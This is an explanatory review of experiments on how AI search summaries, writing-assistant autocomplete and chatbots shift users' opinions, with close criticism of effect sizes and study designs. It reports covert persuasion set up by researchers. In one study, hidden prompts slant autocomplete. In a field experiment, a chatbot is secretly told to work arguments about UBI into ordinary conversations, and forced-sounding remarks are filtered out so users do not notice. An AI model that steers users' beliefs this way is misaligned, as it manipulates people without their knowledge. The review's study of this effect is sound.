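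One summary in this experiment shifted attitudes about four times as much as Velez and colleagues estimated for people who encountered a covertly persuasive chatbot in everyday use. But their study lasted eight weeks, while participants in the summary experiment typically finished in under five minutes and could not click on any of the results. On a real page, some readers would skip the summary and others would check it against its sources.

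### Combining results with a podcast

AI summaries can also be audio. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied 483 people who read a page of search results and listened to an AI-generated podcast on the same question, in either order. The pages contained ten results and a short AI overview. Google's NotebookLM produced the podcasts, with instructions to focus on the supporting side, the opposing side or both. Participants gave their opinion on a seven-point scale before, between and after the two sources.

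People who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes significantly more than people who began with the search results. Attitudes also changed more on moderately controversial questions, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on abortion, immigration or gun control. People who encountered opposing views changed their attitudes less, particularly when the second source repeated the same side. Wang and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on AI literacy, intellectual humility or enjoyment of hard thinking.

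The study was exploratory, and everyone received both sources, so it cannot show how much either would have changed opinions alone. An earlier comparison, cited in the study as preliminary work, found no significant difference between podcasts and result pages. The new result suggests that the order in which people encounter two sources may matter even when neither is more persuasive overall. It also complicates the idea that repeating a slant in several formats always strengthens its effect.

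### Toward a test in ordinary searches

One group ran all the suggestion and answer-box experiments, and independent researchers have not yet repeated them in full. Leung and Urminsky's findings support the general idea that a query's wording affects beliefs, but they did not test whether negative suggestions change votes. The experiment on AI summaries is larger and better controlled than Epstein's, but it is also a single study. Its summaries were as one-sided as the instructions could make them, and nobody has measured whether a summary with half the slant would have half the effect. These experiments also don't measure how slanted real search engines are.

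The participants also had no need for the information. Someone who searches for raw milk because a neighbour sells it may read more carefully, or may already have decided to buy some. Benefit summaries most influenced people who knew little about the topic. Such people have more reason to look it up, so real searchers could be more susceptible than a random sample, but they could also be more likely to read past the summary.

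A browser extension like those in the feed trials could help settle this. Volunteers would type their own queries for several weeks, and the extension would randomly assign each person to see the usual summary, a balanced one or none. The researchers would record which pages people opened and survey their opinions a month later. If the effect on people who saw a slanted summary were 0.068 SD, as with the covert chatbot, and everyone searched for the topic, the trial would need about 3,400 people per group by the usual sample-size formula. If only a quarter searched for it, the average effect across the group would be a quarter as large, and the trial would need sixteen times as many people, about 54,000 per group.

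## Writing assistants: effects on the writer's opinions

Unlike a search summary, which the user only reads, a writing assistant can add words to the user's own text. Someone commenting on the tram vote might type "I think the tram" and see a suggested ending in grey, "will bring shoppers back to the centre", which they can accept by pressing a key. If the tool's language model produces favourable endings more often than critical ones, many residents will see a favourable ending even though nobody set out to persuade them, which is an example of latent persuasion.

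### Posts about social media

Jakesch and colleagues ran the experiment that started this line of research, using GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released before ChatGPT. They asked American participants to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit discussion on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that suggested text in favour of social media, and 491 to write with one that suggested text critical of it. Whenever a writer paused for three quarters of a second, the assistant requested a continuation from the model and displayed it letter by letter. Writers could accept the suggestion word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

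The software slanted the suggestions by adding hidden instructions to the writer's text. The first, placed before the text, asked GPT-3 to explain why social media is good, or bad, for society. The model still tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the team added a second instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, independent judges found that 86% of the model's suggested full sentences supported the intended side, compared with 62% when the model only finished a sentence the writer had begun.

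The judges also labelled the 9,223 sentences in the finished posts. People who wrote alone argued that social media is bad for society in 38% of their sentences and that it is good in 28%. Jakesch and colleagues report that the favourable assistant made people 2.04 times more likely to argue that social media is good, and the critical one made them 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad.

These ratios come from a logistic regression and must refer to odds, not shares. If the critical share of sentences had doubled from 38% to 76%, at most 24% could have been favourable. With critical sentences scored as −1 and favourable ones as +1, the average would then be −0.52 or lower, but it was about −0.39 in the published results. The odds ratios imply that the critical share rose from 38% to about 55% with the critical assistant, and the favourable share from 28% to about 44% with the favourable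 one. These effects are still large, at about 0.5 SD each. Waldron (2023) wrote in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, which overstates the result.

The writers' own opinions moved less than half as far. In the survey after the task, 35% of those who had written alone said social media is good for society, 33% said it is not, and the rest were undecided. Among those who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said it is good. If the three answers are treated as evenly spaced, this is a shift of 0.22 SD, which implies that the share saying it is not good fell to about 25%. The critical assistant moved answers 0.19 SD the other way. Given the group sizes, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.10 to 0.34 SD for the favourable assistant and 0.07 to 0.31 SD for the critical one.

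Because the control group had no assistant, these estimates combine the effect of the slant with any effect of using an assistant at all. Comparing the two slanted groups avoids this problem because their assistants differed only in which side they favoured. The two groups' opinions ended up 0.41 SD apart. Each assistant shifted opinions about as much as the one-sided search summaries in Xu and colleagues' experiment, which moved attitudes by 0.25 to 0.27 SD.

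### What the writers accepted and noticed

Participants typed 63% of their sentences unaided and accepted another 11.5% whole from the assistant. They wrote the remaining quarter jointly with the model, usually by starting a sentence and accepting the model's ending. About one participant in four took no suggestions, and one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post.

Paid participants may accept a ready-made sentence to finish sooner. Among people who spent less than 160 seconds writing, the assistant moved the opinion in the post by 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 among those who spent four to six minutes. Convenience probably explains part of this gap, but accepting suggestions also saves time, so the assistant itself affected how quickly people wrote. Convenience is a poor explanation for the shift in survey answers, since every answer takes equally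 little effort.

Few writers noticed the assistant's slant. When the assistant supported a person's apparent opinion, only 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. When it contradicted that opinion, 30% said this, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. Only about a third of people with a supportive assistant thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about a fifth of people with an opposing one.

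When the researchers asked participants what the study was about, around 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. If all of them had matched their answers to the assistant that favoured social media, the share calling social media good would have risen by about 9 percentage points (0.14 × 0.65), nearly the whole observed effect. But every one of them would have had to recognise the slant and go along with it, and Mummolo and Peterson found that telling participants a study's hypothesis did not change its results. A demand effect is therefore unlikely to be the main explanation.

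### Five more issues

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose a topic on which few people hold entrenched views. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, then led much of the same team in two preregistered experiments on more political questions. *Science Advances* published them in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The details below come from press coverage, chiefly *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

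| | Jakesch and colleagues | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, experiment 1 | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Topic | Social media | Standardised testing in education | Death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Direction of the slant | For or against | For | Liberal or conservative, depending on the topic |
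| Opinion measured before writing | No | No | Yes, weeks earlier |
| Additional groups | None | Static list of arguments | Warning or debriefing |

In the experiment on standardised testing, the assistant offered phrases of about 24 words. Participants then answered questions about testing and several unrelated topics, which made the survey's purpose harder to guess. On a five-point scale, those who had written with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to the view in its suggestions than those who had written alone.

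Half a point is about an eighth of the scale's range. It is roughly ten times the average effect of a campaign advertisement on a candidate's favourability in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, though opinions of presidential candidates are probably harder to move than opinions of school tests. The average also doesn't show how many people changed sides. Half of the participants might have moved by one point, for example from "not sure" to a mild yes, or one in eight might have moved from one end of the scale to the other.

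The suggestions could contain real arguments, and reading an argument could change someone's mind whether or not it appears as a completion. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives the example of a participant who began a sentence on the death penalty with "In my view". The assistant continued it by claiming that the penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

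Williams-Ceci and colleagues therefore gave another group a static list of the model's arguments before they wrote. The live completions moved opinions more than the list did. Asia Business Daily's *User Attitudes Tend to Align with AI's Perspective* reports that Choi Kiyeong, a retired professor of electrical and computer engineering at Seoul National University, considered this the interesting result, since it is no surprise that eloquent text persuades people. The comparison is good evidence that how the assistant presents its arguments matters. But people saw the list once, before writing, while the completions kept appearing and responded to what the writer had just typed. Repetition, timing or relevance could each explain the difference.

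About 30% of participants in this experiment accepted no suggestions, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. Because this group was self-selected, it may have differed from the control group from the start. The comparison probably understates how far their attitudes moved, because in the earlier experiment people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text. If the same was true here, those who rejected every suggestion would have begun less favourable to testing than average.

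However, the coverage leaves some doubt about how large the effect was among people who accepted no suggestions. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could describe an average over everyone. If they had not moved, an average shift of 0.45 points would require the other 70% to have moved by an average of 0.64 points. Still, an effect on people who reject every suggestion is plausible. *Reactive Writers*, a later study of how people work with an opinionated assistant, suggests that writers accepted only ideas they agreed with but could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them.

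### Warnings and debriefings

In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and debriefed others right after. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, an information scientist at Cornell and co-author of both papers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

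Accounts of the warning differ. Science News compares it to the notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and Scientific American describes it as a warning about misinformation. Dolan and Naaman both describe an explicit statement that the assistant was biased. If they are right, the result is more striking, because a general reminder about errors gives people little reason to distrust an opinion.

Naaman's conclusion is also stronger than a sample of this size can support. Suppose the team split the 1,097 people evenly into four groups: writing alone, an assistant with no warning, an assistant with a warning, and an assistant with a debriefing. Each group would have about 274 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.24 SD between two groups. If the SD was 1.2 points on the five-point scale, that difference is 0.29 points, more than half of a 0.5-point shift. Accounting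 for people's earlier opinions would make the test more sensitive, but it could still easily miss a warning that reduced the effect by a quarter.

Warnings worked better in the search experiment on the British election, where a banner and labels together removed about two thirds of the effect. Searchers who see a warning can scroll down to the other side's pages, but writers have to think of the missing arguments themselves. Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether warnings only work if they appear alongside the suggestions as people write.

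An independent group found that warnings also do little to change how people treat AI text. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested pop-up disclaimers on 669 British writers. One version cautioned that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. Writers who received a disclaimer had to acknowledge it before editing an AI-written paragraph and again before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Without a disclaimer, writers edited 23.1% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version 57.8% of the time. None of the disclaimers reliably changed either figure. The assistants had no deliberate slant, and the experiment measured what writers did with the text, so it does not show whether a warning protects their opinions.

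The failed debriefing also matters for research ethics, because researchers who mislead participants often rely on an explanation afterwards to undo any harm. Jakesch and colleagues sent participants an explanation of the experiment and a link to balanced information about social media. If the later result holds, the explanation alone may not have reversed the shift.

### Opinions before the task

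Jakesch and colleagues did not measure opinions before the writing task, because they feared people would feel committed to their first answer. Random assignment makes a baseline unnecessary for estimating the average effect, but a baseline would show whether the groups happened to differ at the start.

The team instead asked people at the end what they had believed before the discussion. These answers also differed between the groups, by 0.14 SD. Participants may have misremembered their earlier opinions as closer to their new ones, or the groups may have differed from the beginning. A chance difference this large is unlikely, because 0.14 SD is more than two standard errors for groups of this size. But if the groups did differ from the beginning, that difference would account for more than half of the effect on opinions.

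The problem is more serious for comparisons between people who agreed with the assistant and people who did not, including the figures on who noticed its slant. Jakesch and colleagues grouped participants by the opinions they recalled holding, which the assistant had already influenced, so some people counted as agreeing with it may have started out undecided.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues largely answered this objection in their second experiment. They recorded participants' opinions weeks before the task, and people with an assistant moved from their earlier opinions toward its side, while the control group did not. The gap of several weeks also made participants less likely to remember their first answer and repeat it for consistency. Together, this experiment and the result on standardised testing also answer the objection that the original finding might be specific to social media.

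The warnings also provide some evidence against a demand effect. They drew attention to the assistant's bias, which would have given people trying to please the researchers a clearer idea of what the study was about, and given people who resented being steered a reason to resist. The shift stayed about the same, although the test was too small to rule out a modest change in either direction.

### A stronger slant than most products have

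None of these experiments measures how an ordinary writing assistant affects opinions. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant to explore what a model could do, and they expect most real products to be less one-sided. GPT-3 tended to continue the writer's own argument unless they gave it a second hidden instruction, which supports this expectation. An assistant that echoes its user could reinforce existing opinions, but it would not move everyone in the same direction.

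Real products, however, are not neutral. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), an audit conducted before the Swedish election, cites earlier evidence of political biases that vary between models and languages. It tests writing requests issue by issue because a single left-right score can hide such differences. In July, The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) reported that AI editing tools shift the stance of social media posts even when users tell them not to. These findings show that ordinary tools can have a slant, but not that the slant changes what the writer believes.

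The effect on opinions may depend on how strongly the assistant favours one side. In the social media experiment, 86% of the complete suggested sentences supported the intended side and at most 6% opposed it, a difference of at least 80 percentage points. For an assistant that favoured one side 60% of the time and the other 40%, the difference would be 20 points. If the effect were proportional to this difference, the assistant would shift opinions by roughly 0.055 SD instead of 0.22 SD. Detecting an effect that small would take about 5,200 people per group, ten times as many as Jakesch and colleagues had. But nobody has measured whether the effect is proportional. A mild slant might have no effect, or it might have a larger effect than this estimate because people have less reason to resist it.

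The experiments also differ from ordinary use. Jakesch and colleagues paid participants $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, on a topic they had not chosen. Email assistants usually complete messages about meetings and invoices, and few people use them to write about the death penalty. Nearly everyone given a slanted assistant in these experiments would have seen its suggestions, so the results approximate the effect on people who see such suggestions. In daily life, the average effect across all users would be smaller because many would never write about the issue.

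Paid participants may already have opinions on the topics they are assigned. Röttger and colleagues gave 1,501 British adults randomly chosen political propositions. Participants' median rating of how important the issue was to them was 65 out of 100, and their median confidence in their view was 74. These ratings make it less likely that such experiments only record opinions invented on the spot, but they don't show that the same people would accept a stranger's wording in a letter to their employer or member of parliament.

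### Replication and lasting effects

The 2026 paper does not answer the objection that the evidence comes largely from one group. Four of its six authors also wrote the 2023 paper, which had five authors. Waldron reports that the original team had already repeated its result on another topic. These repetitions make a chance finding unlikely, but they do not rule out a problem with the experiments' shared methods. Jakesch and colleagues have published their data and materials, which makes an independent repetition easier.

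Searches found no independent replication that measured the writer's opinions. They also found no null results, though unpublished ones would be hard to find. The closest independent evidence concerns the text. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) found that slanted single-word suggestions changed the characters people put in their stories, but only partly overcame familiar gender stereotypes. A writer can change a fictional detective from a man to a woman without changing their beliefs.

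How long the effect lasts is also unknown. Jakesch and colleagues call the shift "likely transient, inconsequential" in their discussion of research ethics, but warn elsewhere that models could influence opinions on an unknown scale. They suggest that a single session may understate the effect of using a slanted assistant every day, though Velez and colleagues found only a very small effect after eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured opinions weeks before the writing task but not weeks after it.

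Some studies of conversations with AI have followed participants for longer, including one with a three-week follow-up on a chatbot that favoured social media. *Durable attitude change using active processing*, a 2025 master's thesis, tracked people for up to eighteen weeks after an open dialogue with an AI. Most attitude changes lasted a week, but by seven weeks only narrative arguments still had an effect. Those participants had discussed the issue directly with the AI, so the effect of a completion that someone reads in a second and then deletes may fade much sooner.

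## How suggested sentences change the text and its readers

The experiments on writing assistants compare what people wrote and believed with and without suggestions, but they show little about what happens while someone is typing. To study that process, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people from the United States and Britain for *Reactive Writers* (2026). Each had just written about social media with an assistant slanted for or against it. The interviewer replayed the session on screen, paused when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking.

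### Reactive writing

In classic theories of writing, writers search their memory for ideas and then put them into words. Many of the interviewees instead started with the assistant's idea and searched their memory for something to say about it. Bhat and colleagues call this reactive writing and describe it in three steps.

The first is attention capture. The suggestion appears when the writer pauses for a second or two, often to work out what to say next. "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing," one participant said. "I'm reading the sentence." The same person started typing faster to keep suggestions from appearing.

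Next, the writer decides whether they agree. Many participants accepted a sentence as long as it didn't contradict their views. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". A true sentence can still change the balance of a text. A resident who wanted to praise the tram's shorter journeys may agree that building it will be noisy, and end up with a post about noise. Some participants were also more willing to accept fluent sentences because they took fluency as a sign of expertise. Two came to trust the assistant enough to press the tab key without reading the suggestion to the end.

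In the last step, the writer adapts the suggestion by shortening it, changing a word or adding an example from their own life. One participant deleted "overall" from the claim that social media is good for society overall, then described a personal experience to explain why they agreed. Even a rejected suggestion could set the topic, because some people wrote replies to suggestions they disliked.

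Participants said they felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, even though the assistant determined which ideas they saw. One limitation of the interviews is that pausing a replay at each suggestion encourages people to explain their writing in terms of suggestions.

### What the writing logs add

Bhat and colleagues looked for these steps in a larger sample, 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions from the social media experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. This is a second analysis of the same data, not a replication, and three of its four authors also worked on the original paper. People wrote without an assistant in 462 of the sessions.

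Participants with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds, whereas the control group's pauses would have triggered suggestions for only 72 seconds. Bhat and colleagues attribute the difference to people evaluating the suggestions, but some of it may have been waiting, because the software revealed each suggestion letter by letter. The small time saving is also weaker evidence of distraction than it seems, because much of the time spent on a short essay goes into thinking, and accepting a suggested sentence does not necessarily replace that.

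A more informative analysis used a language model to sort the text and the suggestions into 20 topics. Addiction and distraction, for example, accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the essays written with it. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by 3.97. When the researchers counted only words that people had typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high (1.50 to 1.82). An increase of that size would take a topic from 10% of essays to about 15%.

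But what people wrote could also have influenced the suggestions. The assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed, so someone who had already started on addiction would get more suggestions about addiction. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is not strictly causal. Random assignment supports the narrower conclusion that people with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and that those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections and about friends and family. To show that this extends beyond accepted suggestions, the researchers would need to compare the topics each group typed unaided.

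### Why an opinion might follow the text

Jakesch and colleagues consider several explanations for the shift in writers' own opinions. The simplest is that the assistant gave writers new information. One of the 19 interviewees said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without it. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information fully explains the shift, because the slant was already present in people's first sentences and did not build up as arguments accumulated. This evidence is weak because it concerns the text rather than opinions, and a writer could read a new argument before finishing the first sentence. The later experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues is a better test. In that experiment, a list of arguments moved opinions less than live completions did.

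Writers may also defer to a source that seems expert. Only 15% of participants in the social media experiment said the assistant lacked knowledge or expertise when it contradicted their opinion. In conversations, doubts about the source do seem to reduce persuasion. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people in the stronger of two bias treatments rated a chatbot 0.31 SD less persuasive than the comparison group did. If deference explained the effect of writing assistants, warnings about bias should weaken that effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings did not detectably weaken it, which is weak evidence against deference.

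A third explanation is self-perception, the theory that people with weak attitudes infer what they think from what they have done. Someone who has just posted in favour of the tram may conclude that they must like it. Cognitive dissonance theory makes a similar prediction, but because people find it uncomfortable to hold a belief that conflicts with their behaviour. Both theories predict a larger change when people feel they chose to write the text.

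A replication across many laboratories supports only part of this. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, students who wrote in favour of a tuition increase changed their attitudes more than students who wrote a neutral essay. Having a choice of what to write made no difference. So writing in favour of a view can move the writer toward it, but perhaps not for the reasons these theories give. Bhat and colleagues suggest self-persuasion, in which people find arguments more convincing when they develop the arguments themselves. Writers who add a personal example to the assistant's claim would persuade themselves in this way.

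Self-perception also requires writers to see the text as their own. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes earlier work in which people felt less ownership when AI did the writing than when it did the editing. It also describes a study in which people felt little ownership of postcards that an AI had written but still did not credit the AI as the author. Someone who accepts AI suggestions for most of a post may therefore have less reason to treat the post as evidence of their own opinion. But Jakesch and colleagues found a strong influence on people who often accepted suggestions, though many of these people may have agreed with the assistant from the start.

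Finally, a suggestion acts as a default, so it is likely to end up in the post. Like convenience, a default can explain a different answer in a later survey only if one of the other processes follows and changes a belief.

Researchers could distinguish these explanations by changing one feature of the assistant at a time.

| Change to the experiment | Explanation that predicts a smaller shift in opinion |
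|---|---|
| Everyone reads all the assistant's arguments before writing, including the control group | New information |
| Researchers describe the assistant as unreliable | Deference to an expert source |
| Writers can read suggestions but not accept them | Inferring an opinion from one's own text |
| Two opposing suggestions appear side by side | The pull of a default |

The last change would also give writers new arguments, so testing it would require a comparison group that sees both suggestions with one preselected. All of these tests would be expensive because detecting a change that halves the original shift would take nearly 1,600 people per group.

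### What readers infer about the writer

The text also reaches people who never used the assistant. Röttger and colleagues, who found that disclaimers did little to change how writers treat AI text, measured the text's effect on readers in their main study. In that study, 1,501 British adults each gave their opinions on three political propositions as a rating, a list of reasons and a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a new paragraph from one of these answers, and the writer edited it until it reflected their view. Writers left 77% of the AI paragraphs unchanged and preferred them to their own in 63% of cases.

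Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without being told that AI might be involved. The main comparison leaves out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own version, so it covers AI text that people might have used.

| Readers' impression | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Text is informative | +23.4 |
| Writer is optimistic | +9.6 |
| Writer is confident | +7.8 |
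| Writer has extreme political opinions | +4.5 |
| Writer is angry | −3.7 |
| Writer is open to changing their mind | −0.8 |

Readers also thought the writers were better educated and had higher incomes. The distortions were about half as large when the model rewrote a finished paragraph as when it worked from a rating or a list of reasons.

Perceived extremity rises in whichever direction the writer already leans, rather than consistently to the left or right. Someone mildly in favour of a policy, for example, comes across as a firm supporter. Most writers said they did not want this, but it was hard to remove without losing qualities they liked. In a follow-up study, telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no clear effect (a distortion of 6.2 points instead of 7.4, p = 0.08). The researchers then had the model write several drafts and used readers' earlier ratings to predict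 which one would best match the writer's stance. This reduced the distortion to 3.4 points, but the text seemed less clear and confident, and writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

AI-assisted paragraphs were also more persuasive. Among 7,996 new readers, they moved opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than the human paragraphs did. This advantage was 2.87 points for the pairs in which AI had changed readers' impressions most, and undetectable where it had changed them least. In a separate game, 802 readers entrusted an average of 1.56 pence more, out of 20, to the supposed author of an AI-assisted paragraph.

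Röttger and colleagues conclude that the distortion itself makes the text more persuasive. But they selected these pairs of human and AI paragraphs by their ratings instead of randomly varying the distortion. AI changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so the high-distortion pairs probably contained weaker human paragraphs. The AI version in those pairs could have been more persuasive only because it was better written.

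Other research suggests that AI can also make writing less opinionated. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on the question. This is a relative increase, so it could be a rise from 10% to 17% of essays. The two findings may be compatible, because Röttger and colleagues gave the model each writer's opinion before it wrote. A person who asks for an essay without stating an opinion may get a balanced one and leave it that way. Abdulhai and colleagues also found that models substantially changed the meaning of older human essays even when told to correct only the grammar.

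### When posts change but opinions do not

A community's expressed opinion can therefore shift while its private opinion stays the same. Suppose 1,000 residents comment on the tram, and privately 500 support it and 500 oppose it. Half of each side writes with an assistant that favours the tram, and one in five of the 250 critics who use it posts a favourable comment. Those 50 comments make the split 550 to 450. Nobody has changed their mind, but a council reading the comments sees a ten-point lead. Undecided residents may see it too and assume that most of their neighbours want the tram.

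In the social media experiment, anyone who judged the shift in writers' opinions from their posts alone would have overstated it more than twofold.

An assistant that favours neither side could also mislead the town by making supporters and opponents both sound firmer, as in Röttger and colleagues' study. Average opinion in the comments might stay the same while the town appeared more divided than it was. How much this matters depends on how much of the text people write with AI. The share is already large in one specialised setting, peer review at a recent leading AI conference, where Abdulhai and colleagues put it at 21% of reviews.

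### Writing that becomes more alike

When many people use the same few models, their writing can also lose variety. Röttger and colleagues found that readers' impressions varied less for AI-assisted paragraphs on 22 of 29 measures. Writers whose own paragraphs had seemed unusually hesitant gained 18.3 points in perceived confidence, while those who had seemed very confident gained only 2.6. Some of this gap would arise without AI, because a paragraph that gets unusually low ratings from one small group of readers will tend to get higher ratings from another group. But this tendency cannot explain why the spread of confidence ratings also shrank, from 24.1 to 20.5 points.

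The loss of variety may not affect everyone equally. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to draft an email asking for leave. Some wrote with autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which the team had not prompted to favour any culture. The first festival it suggested was always Christmas, and the first food was always pizza or sushi. Indians who chose Diwali tended to describe it in more general terms, mentioning lights, sweets and family gatherings instead of particular acts of worship.

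On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between Indian and American essays rose from 0.48 to 0.54 with AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian essays 0.22 SD closer to unaided American ones, and American essays 0.12 SD closer to unaided Indian ones. This is consistent with a pull toward American style, but the statistics make it look more certain than it is. The similarity comparison treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent, although they come from only 118 people, and the paper does not test whether 0.22 differs from 0.12. A classifier's accuracy at identifying the writer's country from the leave request also fell from 82.9% to 60%, which suggests that the change goes beyond references to food and festivals.

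Assistants can also influence how people present themselves. *Reactive Writers* cites an earlier study in which suggestions nudged people to write about themselves from a different angle and, as with social media, affected which subjects seemed worth mentioning.

### Showing writers an AI's values

One possible remedy is to make writers think of the assistant as having a point of view. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) gave similar writing tasks to 149 Indians and Americans. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of GPT-4o's answers to survey questions about topics such as religion, family and trust. One group saw only the chart, another answered the same questions first, and a third saw their own answers next to the AI's.

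Across the three groups, the share of the essay that came from AI averaged 20% lower than among people who saw no chart. The reduction was statistically significant only for the group that saw the chart without answering the questions first, where the AI's share fell from 36.4% to 23.8%. The direct comparison of values did not work best, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

Even the significant result is fragile, because the test counted each person's two essays as independent observations. If the AI's shares in the two essays had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would rise to about 0.02, just above the corrected threshold of 0.0167. Essays in the successful group were less alike than those written without the chart, but essays in the other two groups were more alike.

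Gao and colleagues did not measure whether the chart protected anyone's opinions. Accepting less AI text should help if people infer their views from what they have written, but would make little difference if reading the suggestion itself changes their minds.

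## Covert nudges in everyday chatbot use

Search engines and writing assistants mostly work on a subject the user has chosen, but a chatbot can also introduce a new one. For example, it might respond to a question about household savings with a remark about universal basic income (UBI). Velez and colleagues ran a field experiment on such remarks. It is the closest test so far of what a company could achieve by secretly instructing a chatbot to favour one side of an issue.

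### A chatbot with hidden instructions

In the summer of 2026, the team emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and invited them to use a chatbot it had built. The chatbot offered web search, voice and file uploads, much like a commercial product. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. For the first four weeks, the team paid participants to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims, so that they would get used to it. Average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

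The team then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's earlier view of UBI, while the other 1,738 used the same chatbot without these instructions. The team also assigned 632 of those 1,738 to a conversation in the final survey in which a chatbot would openly try to change their mind about UBI, and 514 of them answered the survey. Everyone else who took the survey chatted about autumn instead.

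Hidden instructions required the chatbot to wait until a conversation touched on a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty, then explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation. A second model checked whether each remark sounded natural, and the platform deleted forced-sounding closing paragraphs before the user saw them.

Velez and colleagues chose UBI because few Americans have settled views on it and because it fits many everyday conversations. Even so, after five weeks only a third of the treated group had seen the chatbot mention it. The team then added an economics story to the daily news digest and economic topic suggestions to the home page for all groups. By the end, 60% of the treated group had seen at least one mention. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken 11 more weeks.

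Many mentions of universal basic income (UBI) were not clear arguments. The average treated participant had about 2.2 conversations that mentioned UBI, but only 1.2 in which a classifier labeled the chatbot as arguing its assigned side. When the chatbot made remarks against UBI, it often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits.

### Eight weeks of remarks and one conversation

| | Covert remarks, eight weeks | One open conversation |
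|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude to UBI | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade | +0.13 SD | +1.55 SD |
| Chatbot seemed biased | +0.12 SD | +1.28 SD |
| Typical length of the sentences naming UBI | 54 words | 212 words |

The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert remarks, and it clearly changed people's answers (95% interval 0.305 to 0.412 SD). The evidence for the covert effect is borderline. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a preregistered one-sided test, which can detect only a shift in the expected direction. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.05. Seven weekly surveys, which included one of the three final questions, showed no detectable effect in any week and no sign of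 growth.

Timing accounts for some of the gap. People answered the same questions immediately before and after the open conversation, but the last covert remark they saw could be weeks old. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of an open conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the UBI conversation faded at the same rate, it would be about 0.13 to 0.15 SD after a month, only about twice the 0.068 SD estimated for people who had seen a covert argument. Velez and colleagues, who made that estimate, had planned a second survey four weeks later, which would have measured how long both effects lasted, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

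The team's data also suggest that the effect of the remarks faded. Among the 24% of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening to mention UBI in the day before the final survey, the assignment effect was 0.099 SD and the effect on the exposed was 0.14 SD. Among those with an opening at any time in the previous week, the effects were 0.059 and 0.087 SD. This comparison is only suggestive, because the team made it after seeing the results and because people who had just been discussing money may differ from those who had not.

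### Rare exposure or weak remarks

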